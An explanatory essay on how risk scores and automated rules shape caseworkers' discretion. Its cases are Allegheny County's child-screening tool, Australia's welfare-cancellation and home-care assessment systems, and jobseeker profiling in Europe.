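# Risk Scores and Caseworkers in Welfare and Child Protection: Who Decides and Who Answers for the Decision

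## Caseworkers, risk scores and the points where they meet

A caseworker is a public employee or contractor who assesses individual cases and makes or prepares decisions about them. In a benefits office, caseworkers work out whether a claimant qualifies and for how much. In social care, they judge how much help a disabled or elderly person needs, and in child protection, whether a report of neglect calls for a visit to the family. Much of the job is reading files, questioning people whose accounts conflict, and writing down a decision that a court or the person concerned may later dispute. Many agencies now give caseworkers a computed score, flag or classification to use in that decision, and sometimes an amount that has already been calculated.

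The result can arrive early or late in a case. In child protection it usually arrives at screening, when the agency decides whether to investigate a report of maltreatment ("screened in") or not ("screened out"). Benefit agencies pay far more claims than they can examine, so software may flag some for closer examination, without making a finding about them. Later in a case, a computed result can set a level of support. A caseworker fills in a questionnaire about what a person can do alone, and software converts the answers into weekly hours of care or a budget. A computed result can also stop a payment, for instance when a required document has not arrived by the deadline, or create a debt, when software recalculates someone's past entitlement from newer income records and the agency demands the difference back.

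How much is left for a caseworker to do after a result is computed varies widely. A flagged claim or a screened-in report still goes to a caseworker, who may find nothing wrong. A stopped payment or a debt notice affects the person immediately, and a caseworker may not look at the case until that person complains. Whether a wrong outcome was the score's decision, the caseworker's or the agency's depends largely on how the result was computed and what the agency told its staff to do with it.

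### Written rules and fitted models

A rule-based system is software that applies rules written in advance and does not learn from data. An example of such a rule is "If declared income exceeds the limit, stop the payment." The rules usually come from a statute or a policy manual, and anyone who has the rule and the facts can redo the result by hand. If the result is wrong, either the rule misstates the law or policy, or the facts entered were false. A faulty rule produces the same error in every case that meets its condition.

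A risk score is a number, computed from records, that ranks people by the estimated chance of some future or hidden event. To build one, developers collect past cases and choose an outcome that the files record. They then fit a model, using a statistical procedure to find the weights on each item of information that best separate the cases where the outcome occurred from those where it did not. They convert the model's estimates into a scale that staff can read, and the agency picks a threshold, the score at or above which it treats a case differently.

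If a model gives a family a 25% chance of some event and the event never happens, that does not show that the estimate was wrong. Such estimates can only be tested against the outcomes of many families. A caseworker who doubts a particular score therefore has little to check it against, whereas one who doubts a rule can look it up.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In August 2016 the Department of Human Services (DHS) in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, began to use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call it the first automated predictive risk model to aid decisions in child protection. Two of the three helped to design the tool.

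The score is relevant to only some of the county's reports. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), state law requires staff to investigate every report of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. Staff have discretion to investigate or close reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. After the tool's introduction, about 82% of reports were discretionary.

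Before 2016, the call screeners, the caseworkers who take these reports, had access to a large store of linked county records but little guidance on how to use it. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the county could not confirm whether a screener had looked at the records, and screeners never learned what happened to the families they had screened in or out. Erin Dalton, the department's director, argued in an Associated Press article carried by the Pulitzer Center that workers should not have to make some 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

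The county also had figures to support its case. An older web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, cites an analysis in which staff had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The developers' report, *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017), gives 25% for the first figure but only 24% for the second, presumably because it defines the low-risk group differently. Because the report uses the model's scores to decide which cases count as high risk, its figures show how often screeners and the model would have disagreed, but not that the screeners were mistaken.

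To build the first version, the researchers took 76,964 records, each for one child in one report, from April 2010 to April 2014. They attached more than 800 variables to each record, including earlier reports, jail bookings, juvenile probation, receipt of welfare, mental health and drug treatment, and the poverty rate of the neighbourhood. The records covered the child, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and others named in the report. The researchers dropped the variables that predicted poorly and kept 112.

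Choosing the outcome was harder, because the researchers could not predict maltreatment itself. Much of it goes unreported, no file records it reliably, and deaths and near-deaths were too few to model. The researchers instead chose two events recorded in the agency's files: a new report within two years of a screen-out, and a placement in foster care within two years of a screen-in. Version 2, which replaced the first after November 2018, predicted only removal from the home. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that it dropped new reports because repeated calls can result from a custody dispute, for example, and because screeners had found that high scores for a new report often did not match the cases they thought worth investigating. Version 2 also left out public-benefit records, whose format had changed, and added birth records and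 the allegation itself.

Since then the score has estimated the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. Removal is itself a decision that caseworkers prepare and a judge makes. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is not the same as court-ordered removal. The choice of which event should stand in for harm depends on values as much as statistics.

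A model trained on removals might predict the agency's habits and reveal little about danger to children. The developers tested for this with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Among children whose highest score in version 1 was 20, 3.14% had a hospital visit for physical assault, against 0.18% of those who scored 1, so the score is related to harm recorded outside the agency's files. For version 2 they added cancer as a placebo, since a maltreatment score should not predict it. Across all children, the link with cancer was too weak to distinguish from chance. Among non-Black children, however, a high-risk report was associated with 1.68 times the odds of a later cancer visit, not far below the 1.89 for injuries. That result is hard to reconcile with the developers' conclusion that the tool identifies only the risk of abuse-related injuries.

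### What the screener sees

The scale runs from 1 to 20, and each step holds 5% of the children in the data behind the model. The score is a rank, not a probability, so a 20 places a child in the top 5%. In the version 2 test data, roughly 55% of the reports that scored 20 led to a removal within two years. A report that names several children takes the highest of their scores, which helps explain why scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15% of children but about 24% of all reports.

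A screener questions the person who called, looks up the family's records and rates risk and safety by hand before running the tool and consulting a supervisor. In the first version, the screen showed a number and a category, with an alert reading "mandatory screen-in" for the highest placement scores. According to the county's older web page, staff must investigate at that level. But supervisors could override the requirement if they documented the override, and staff were told in training that the tool did not mandate a response to any report.

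Version 2 turned the requirement into a default, which a supervisor could change with a written justification. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the rules as of April 2024. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects closing the report. Supervisors regularly override these defaults. For all other reports, the screener sees the score and no recommendation.

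The county has broadened the low-risk rule since 2019, when it applied only to scores of 10 or less in families where every child was at least 12. These made up about 4% of reports. The statistical model did not require the change. The protocols are a small rule-based system that the county has placed on top of the model and can rewrite at any time.

Once a report is screened in, the score drops out of sight. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees it.

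### Why most alarms can be false

Given one report that ended in removal and one that did not, the version 2 model scores the first higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This figure measures how well the model ranks pairs of reports, so it does not mean that about three in four high-scoring families will lose a child to foster care.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports, and 100 of them will end in a removal within two years, a base rate of 10%. These numbers are invented. The agency sets a score threshold that flags 60 of those 100 reports, along with a fifth of the other 900, or 180. Of the 240 flagged reports, 60, or one in four, will end in a removal. The other 180 are false alarms, and 40 reports below the threshold will also end in a removal. False alarms outnumber correct flags because reports that don't end in a removal are nine times as common as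 those that do.

The share of alarms that are true is *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *t* is the share of true cases that the threshold catches, and *f* is the share of other cases that it catches by mistake. Here that is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. The table also shows the results for a stricter threshold and for the original threshold applied to a rarer event.

| Per 1,000 reports (invented) | Base rate 10% | Base rate 10%, stricter threshold | Base rate 2% |
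|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with the outcome | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 60 | 35 | 12 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 | 196 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 65 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 25% | 44% | 6% |

A stricter threshold spares many families an investigation but misses more children. No threshold for this score avoids both errors, so somebody at the agency has to decide how many needless investigations to accept to avoid missing one case. The last column shows that when an event is rare, as child deaths are, almost all the cases flagged by even a useful score are false alarms.

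The real figures for the AFST's first version are close to those in the first column. Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated that the mandatory category would cover 24% of reports. The placement rate within two years was 9.7% overall and 22% in that category, so about 78% of the reports that the rule marked for compulsory investigation did not lead to foster care in that time. The developers give a much higher rate for version 2, 47.6%, but they tested it only on reports that staff had already chosen to investigate, and they counted a success if any child on the report went into care. Removals were more common among the investigated reports from the start, so comparing the two percentages does not show how much the model improved.

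Simple rules do worse than the model on the same test. In the 2017 report, the rule "at least two reports in the past year involving anyone named" picked out 21% of reports, and 15% of those led to a placement. When the model picked the same number of reports, 27% led to a placement. This is a real gain for a county that must ration investigations, but the model still raises nearly three false alarms for every report that leads to a placement. The county also gives up a criterion that a parent could understand and contest.

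"False alarm" here means only that the predicted removal did not happen. The family may still have needed help, and an investigation may have brought help that made removal unnecessary. A true alarm means that the authorities removed the child, which does not prove that they were right to do so. An investigation is a much smaller step than a removal, but the developers acknowledge that it can still disrupt and stigmatise a family.

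### The tool's status in 2026

In October 2026 the county's web page still described the AFST as in use, several years after federal scrutiny of it began. An Associated Press report carried by WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, said that several people had filed civil-rights complaints about the tool in the autumn of 2022, and that lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had urged people to file them. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023), a research organisation that examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that both the ACLU and the Justice Department worried that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. The ACLU's researchers calculated that a history of using county mental health and other behavioural health services could add up to three points to a child's score, according to an Associated Press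 article in Youth Today. Three points can raise a family's score from 15, where the screener has a free choice, to 18, where the software preselects an investigation. The county would not discuss the state of the federal inquiry, and no outcome appears to have become public since.

In 2021 the county took the seven-month-old daughter of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities, after she was hospitalized with dehydration. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that the parents later learned that the agency used the AFST. They sued in 2024, and on March 31, 2026 a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed against the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors (WPXI, 2026). *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) reports that the complaint accuses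 these employees of misstating in their notes how often the parents fed the baby, providing services months late and giving misleading testimony. Neither WPXI nor Ward mentions a score. The county has declined to discuss the case, so it remains unknown whether a score contributed to the decision to investigate the Hackneys. If one did, the county's rules would have prevented the investigating caseworker from seeing it.

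## What discretion is and where it moves when a score is introduced

Allegheny County DHS notes that the county has legal discretion over whether to investigate a report of neglect. The county delegates much of that discretion to screeners and their supervisors, but it can also take some back, as it did when it made investigation the default for high-scoring reports.

Discretion is the freedom, in law or in practice, to choose among several permissible decisions in a case. Researchers often quote a broader definition from the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote in 1969 that an officer has discretion wherever "the effective limits on his power" leave him a choice between courses of action, including doing nothing. Because Davis refers to "effective" limits, his definition also covers choices that no statute allows but nobody prevents. In *Dimensions of Discretion*, Hupe (2013)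 uses terms from Evans, a social work researcher, to distinguish two kinds of discretion. De jure discretion is officially recognised authority to decide. De facto discretion is the power to act without that recognition, often because nobody effectively controls what the person does.

Hupe also distinguishes the freedom that rules grant from the way people use it. Two caseworkers with the same authority may behave quite differently, and staff who are given a score may stop using their authority even though the agency's rules still grant it.

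Hupe also briefly mentions the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between weak and strong discretion. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion, because he must use judgement to apply a standard somebody else set. If he may take any five men, he has strong discretion, because no standard settles the choice, although others can still criticise him for choosing carelessly or unfairly. Dworkin also called discretion weak when nobody can reverse an official's decision. A benefits officer who decides whether a claimant had a "reasonable excuse" for missing an appointment has weak discretion in the first sense, and can get the answer wrong. Where discretion is strong, there is no right answer for a statistical model to learn, and a model trained on past decisions can only reproduce the preferences of the people who made them.

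### Freedom that nobody granted

Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) studied public employees who deal directly with citizens, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. He argued that the routines and shortcuts they invent to get through the work "effectively become the public policies they carry out". More rules do not necessarily restrain them. In most American welfare departments, the regulations were so extensive and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic ones and had to apply the rest selectively.

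One of his examples is the Boston Housing Authority. In December 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects by race, it adopted a rule meant to end staff discretion. It would offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused those offers would go to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the rule, and some wanted to keep the better projects for the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told these applicants how to qualify as emergencies. They mislaid some files and retrieved the ones they wanted. Managers at the projects failed to report vacancies, or showed unwelcome applicants only the worst flats. Staff were too overworked for anyone to supervise all this, and the plan failed.

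A computerised waiting list would have made it harder to lose a file, but it would not have stopped managers from leaving vacancies unreported.

Lipsky did not think that agencies could or should remove all discretion. Some situations are too complicated for instructions written in advance, and people want public servants to be impartial but also to respond to unusual circumstances. He expected reformers to keep alternating between limiting discretion and restoring it.

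### From the street to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers changed this freedom. Its first case is the Dutch agency that awarded student grants. Officials there once decided almost everything about a grant. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and in some cases gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis call such an office a street-level bureaucracy, a term they take from Lipsky.

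Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Printing from a template required standard types of decision. These required a standard assessment, and therefore standard information about each student. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed, although they were still formally responsible for the result. A law of 1986 then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff still handle individual cases but only through a computer with most of the decision already programmed into it.

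After another reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data. The agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which software processes routine cases from beginning to end. The remaining staff design and manage the systems, answer questions or deal with objections.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offence, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer permitted a reduction for a missing sign.

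Automation did remove discretion here, because nobody could take the sign into account any more. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the people who turned statutes into software gained a different kind of discretion. They had to define vague terms and decide how to link one agency's records to another's. In the student-grant system, they built in a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected.

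A grant officer's misjudgement affected one student, but the designers' reading of the travel rules was fixed before anyone applied for a grant and affected every student it covered. Bovens and Zouridis therefore see these choices as a form of legislation. They want parliaments to review the software and citizens to have access to its decision trees. They also propose hardship clauses, which let a person ask an official to consider circumstances that the program cannot handle.

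Their account covers only large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under detailed law. If/then rules are easy to program, but a law that lists interests for an official to weigh is not. Screening reports of neglect looks more like weighing interests, but a fitted model can score the reports without a written rule. The designers of a risk score therefore have more to decide than people who program a statute.

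### Design choices in the Allegheny tool

*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 ACLU analysis by Gerchick and colleagues, examines some of these decisions in the AFST. It uses county records from 2010 to 2014 and the model weights in force in July 2021. It begins with a footnote in the developers' 2017 report, in which they call their cut-off for selecting variables "rather arbitrary" and based on "trial and error".

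One design choice was to give the whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. Gerchick and colleagues imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old, but the family comes under the high-risk protocol because of the fifteen-year-old's score. The county already required staff to assess every child on a report, which is a good reason to score them all, but it could have shown the screener all three scores or only the youngest child's.

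This choice changed how scores differed by race. With individual scores, similar shares of Black and non-Black families fell at each level of the scale except the top and bottom. Under the household protocol, 33% of Black households were high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size does not explain the gap, since Black households scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

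The researchers then retrained the model without juvenile probation records. It ranked 73.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.9% for the full model. But among families with such a record, the share labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. These records appeared in 27% of reports involving Black households and 9% of other reports.

The researchers ran a similar test on variables that record whether a person has *ever* been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. A parent cannot change such an entry, however old it is. Removing these variables also reduced the ranking figure to 73.7%. In reports with five or more people, it narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and non-Black households that the tool would recommend for investigation from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The effect of up to three points for a history of behavioural health services comes from the same analysis,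 in which the researchers compared the scores of people whose records were identical except for that one entry about the alleged perpetrator.

When two models predict almost equally well but label different families, somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy. That is good evidence that discretion moved to the designers. The results are weaker evidence about the source of the racial gap, most of which remained after the researchers removed the "ever" variables. The ranking figure is also an average over the whole scale, so a difference of 0.2 points could hide a larger change near a score of 18, where the protocol begins.

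The screeners did not lose all the discretion that the AFST's designers gained, because the protocols cover only some reports. Unlike the Dutch traffic system, the AFST added a layer of choices above caseworkers and left many of their own choices in place.

### Treating like cases alike

The main argument for narrowing caseworkers' discretion is that two people in the same position should get the same result, whoever opens the file. The student whose grant depended on how he travelled to the office did not get that equal treatment. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems, or rule-based software, fully supported them. Most errors occurred where a program covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that the screen-level bureaucracy,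 which mixes person and machine, may be constitutionally the worst of their three types.

In child protection, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared changes over time between groups and found that the AFST reduced racial disparities in screening decisions. This is compatible with what Gerchick and colleagues found, because a tool can label Black families high-risk more often than others and still leave a smaller gap than screeners produced without it.

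Software can compare cases only on the facts that somebody has recorded. If nobody recorded that a road sign was missing, it treats a driver who passed the empty pole the same as one who passed a visible sign. Bovens and Zouridis regard this excessive rigidity as a source of arbitrariness, as partiality was before. The case for more discretion rests on unrecorded facts like the missing sign.

Child-welfare staff interviewed for *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) did not object to scores as such. Thirteen of them (65%) explained that scores from an assessment called 7ei led to practical steps for children and their families, sometimes as simple as a picnic or a sport they had never tried together. The study is more critical of CANS, which scores the needs of an individual child. It argues that CANS keeps workers from using their expertise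 to plan for the whole family, and that services chosen by looking at a child in isolation may work less well. One participant said of a child that "he needed to be with his family" and to have his own culture, which is hard to turn into an item on a form. The interviews show what experienced staff believe a score misses, but they do not show that children did better when staff had more discretion.

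A study by Cheng and colleagues, which the ACLU researchers cite, found that screeners who departed from the AFST's recommendations produced a smaller racial gap than strict adherence would have. Together with Rittenhouse and colleagues' finding, this suggests that the tool and the screeners each corrected some of the other's racial disparities. Neither result supports giving the whole decision to the tool or the screeners alone.

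### A discretion that nobody exercised

In Australia, officials had a legal discretion for more than two years and did not use it. Since 2018 a rule-based system, the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), has set the penalties for people on unemployment and related benefits who miss compulsory tasks, such as job applications and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia pays, reduces and cancels the benefits.

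A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After the third demerit, a contracted employment company interviews the person to check whether the tasks are suitable. After the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment, and anyone it considers capable of the tasks enters the "penalty zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the payment is cancelled and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which reports an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who oversees federal agencies, sets out the stakes. Outside exceptional cases, the main payment is at most A$836.50 a fortnight, already below a poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

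Until April 2022, the only question a Services Australia official had to decide before cancelling a payment was whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If there was no excuse, the law provided that the penalty "must" follow, and the software cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded the failure. On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may", and officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in that person's circumstances. The memorandum accompanying the bill mentioned someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

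The software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, and the officials did not consider the second question either. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, 964 people lost their payments unlawfully in this way before DEWR paused such cancellations on 4 July 2024. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically after the pause, under a different section of the same act.

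The law gave the Australian officials discretion, but their software and procedures left no room to use it. Lipsky found the reverse in Boston, where housing staff exercised discretion that the rules denied them. The Australian case is also hard to square with the view that automation merely moves discretion to designers. The program matched the law in 2018, when the law said "must". DEWR later chose to leave its processes unchanged, but nobody there appears to have realised that the amendment required a fresh judgement in each case.

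The Ombudsman attributed this mostly to assumptions. DEWR told him that it had planned no changes because the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. Its policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked. The lawyers, who thought the policy team understood what the new wording implied, did not consider its legal effect on automated cancellations. In April 2021 Services Australia had asked about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After a meeting that month, DEWR recorded in an email that Services Australia had identified no impacts. Services Australia could not produce any record of how it had reached that view.

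Quality checks did not find the error, because both agencies assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. The checks mainly covered individual decisions, so they would pass a cancellation that followed the procedure even if the procedure was wrong. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024, but it let cancellations continue until July. The Ombudsman thought that the department knew enough to act once it had the draft, and that by waiting it appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers.

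Parliament had foreseen some of this danger, and the 2022 act also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the framework did not exist. DEWR said it had deferred the framework after the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier automated debt scheme, to fit government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman did not accept this as a reason for having no framework, since DEWR could have revised it later.

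DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted all the report's recommendations and said that reductions and cancellations for missed obligations would stay paused until the department could show that the process was lawful. One obvious fix is to add a second question to the official's screen. This would give the official a chance to make the decision, but an official with a long queue could answer as mechanically as the Dutch grant officers pressed their button. Automating the answer with a rule is legally riskier. The Ombudsman's guidance says that Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

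### Language models and the case file

Discretion also does little to help a caseworker if the file omits the facts that would justify an exception. In child welfare, many of those facts are in the case notes. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) cites research in which caseworkers jointly wrote notes on their dealings with families, their uncertainties, the critical decisions and the order of events. A score or a completed form retains little of this information.

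Language models can now draft case notes from a recorded visit or condense a long file for the next reader, and either use changes the record before anyone makes a decision. Suppose a caseworker says a mother may have misunderstood the date of an appointment, and the draft records only that she missed it, which is accurate but leaves out the reason for leniency.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers repeatedly found that child-welfare algorithms concentrate on what is wrong in a family and neglect its strengths. Some tools also use a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment. If a draft summary makes a confused parent sound uncooperative, it could therefore influence the next caseworker and, once somebody enters that judgement as data, a risk score. The caseworker who made the visit can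 correct the draft from memory, but a supervisor who reads it months later cannot.

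## Advice, default or binding result: how much authority a score has

The Australian officials who cancelled job seekers' payments after April 2022 had legal discretion not to, but their software gave them no way to use it. In Allegheny County, a screener who disagrees with a preselected investigation can ask a supervisor to change it. The two offices differ in whether anyone can change a computed result that a caseworker thinks is wrong, who can change it, and how much time, paperwork or trouble with a manager the change involves.

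Sometimes the result is only information. An Allegheny screener who sees a score of 14, for example, gets no recommendation with it. Software can also recommend a particular action but leave the caseworker free to choose another. With a default, the proposed action goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, which requires written reasons or a supervisor's approval. When a result is binding, the caseworker collects and enters the facts, and the software determines an outcome that the caseworker cannot change. An agency can also do without the caseworker, as the Dutch did with speeding fines.

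| Arrangement | Who can change the outcome | What it costs to change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | The caseworker | Nothing beyond the ordinary work of deciding | Mid-range scores in Allegheny County |
| Recommendation | The caseworker | Perhaps an awkward question later | A proposed action that staff may decline |
| Default | The caseworker or a supervisor | Written reasons, approval, or both | Allegheny's high-risk protocol |
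| Binding result | Nobody who handles the case, except by changing the data | A corrected form, or a formal review that the person concerned must request | Home-care funding in Australia |
| No caseworker | An official, after an objection | The affected person's time and effort | Dutch speeding fines |

Further down the table, the person harmed by a mistake has to do more of the work to correct it. That person may be ill or short of money, and may not know there is a mistake.

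### Jobseekers in Poland, Austria and Sweden

The table sets out formal authority, but staff can have much less in practice. In 2014 Poland's labour offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. A clerk asked 24 questions, software computed the profile from the answers, and the clerk could then change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases.

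Researchers who studied the scheme attributed this low rate to clerks' lack of time, fear of their supervisors' reaction and belief that the computer was objective, though it could also mean that the profiles were nearly always right. The rate may also understate the clerks' influence, since a clerk could get a different profile by rewording a question or recording a more convenient answer. Poland abandoned the scheme in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for it.

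The Austrian employment service, the AMS, planned to use a statistical model to sort jobseekers into three groups. The top group would be those with at least a 66% chance of three months' work in the next seven months, and the bottom group those with less than a 25% chance of six months' work in the next two years. The AMS meant to concentrate expensive training on the people in between, and it promised counsellors the final decision on each jobseeker's group. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority stopped the national launch planned for January 2021, partly because it feared that counsellors would routinely adopt the computed group. The launch did not go ahead, so there is no national data on how often counsellors overrode the model to test that fear.

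Sweden's employment service has used a statistical assessment since 2020 to help decide who gets a job-search programme run by private companies. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but the agency has told them to follow the result in most cases. The agency calls the tool decision support, but this instruction makes it work much like a default.

These cases suggest testing any claim that a score is only advisory by looking at how often staff depart from it and what their managers have told them about doing so.

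### How Australia's home-care tool works

In Australia the formal rule is itself strict. Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025 together with a new Aged Care Act, pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with washing for older people who live at home. It has eight ongoing levels of funding, from roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire with an algorithm, determines a person's level. A separate algorithm sets their priority for funding.

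An assessor visits or telephones the older person and fills in the questionnaire, which can take up to three hours when needs are complex. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to decide, then approves the result. Both work for outside organisations under contract. The Australian National Audit Office's *aged care single assessment system* puts those contracts at A$1.5 billion over five years.

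Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe the calculation. The questionnaire includes 11 standard, clinically validated tests of things such as memory, mobility and continence, which assessors use as a case requires. The algorithm processes the answers at three levels. The first is what the person can do, and the second is how well existing help meets their needs. Two people who both struggle to bathe may differ at the second level because one has a daughter who helps. The third level covers "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complicated than that of someone with similar abilities and help.

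This algorithm is only partly "rules-based", the audit office's term for it. According to an internal email of 19 October 2025, the Aged Care Rules, a form of secondary legislation, spell out the first two levels. The Rules did not contain the regression equations that give each compounding factor a weight estimated from data. An assessor who doubted a result could therefore look up only part of the reasoning.

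The equations imitate the judgement of experts who, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, used people's assessment answers to score how much support they would need. The tool therefore still relies on professional judgement, but it applies the average judgement of experts who worked from forms instead of the judgement of an assessor who has spoken to the person.

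Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. In the trials, assessors told the department that they valued these fields, and officials say the notes help assessors write a support plan. That plan covers how to use the funding, after the algorithm has fixed the amount. Some of the people involved in designing the tool had wanted it to take in assessors' notes and adjustments, according to one of them, the consultant Lynda Henderson, whose account HelloCare (2026) reports.

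### How the override disappeared

Development of the tool began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors used it on actors playing older people, and in 2023 the department collected 22,002 assessments in a national trial. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report on a 2026 Senate hearing, says assessors could override the result during the trial period. Officials told the senators that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove this power.

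Assessors learned the final rule much later. The department published the new edition of their manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the scheme started, and prepared talking points for its officials to use in calls to the assessment organisations. If the tool produced level 5, the assessor had to accept it. If asked, officials were to say that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people.

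The override button is still in the software. Staff may use it to recommend a place in residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and the software then prompts them for a reason. The department told the organisations that it would monitor use of the button and address any misuse when managing their contracts. It promised to begin with a "supportive and educational approach", but an organisation that depends on the department for its income has good reason to discourage its staff from using the button.

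The department chose to make the computed level binding, although it already had what it needed to make the level a default: a button, a box for reasons and a team tracking how often people pressed the button.

The department based its legal argument on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each level and, in the department's reading, allows only the computed level. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the section doesn't mention overriding, and that the Senate committee that examined the Rules, on which he sits, saw no sign of such a ban. Both statements can be true, because a rule that lists exactly who belongs at each level leaves an official nothing to override, even if it never mentions overriding. But the list was incomplete while the equations were missing, so the department was asking delegates to treat as settled law a result that nobody could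 fully derive from the published law.

There was also little evidence to support dropping the human decision. The department had asked Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review the data from the 2023 trial. The reviewers mainly assessed whether the data could support a classification system running alongside human funding decisions, and they thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. Their review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to do without a human decision-maker. They also found that assessors had seldom used the tests of cognition in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

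### The case for consistency

The department's main reason for the change was unequal treatment. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that under the old scheme people with similar clinical needs had received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of approved packages were at level four, the old scheme's highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. He said some people had received more than they needed, and A$4 billion had built up unspent.

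These are serious reasons. An older person is not entitled to a generous assessor, just as a Dutch student was not entitled to a lenient grant officer. However, the figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they are not adjusted for age or health, and a region with frailer applicants should approve more top-level packages. Unspent money may also mean that people could not find a provider.

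A binding formula removes only some of the inequality. Two assessors who give the same answers now get the same level, but they may still answer differently after meeting the same person, and they conduct around 24% of assessments by telephone. Open Forum adds that each of the 11 validated tools has its own error rate and that these errors compound, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out. It also points out that no studies show how well the integrated assessments predict which services people later use or how they fare. Without such studies, neither side can say how much of the old variation was error and how much was a sensible response to facts the form leaves out.

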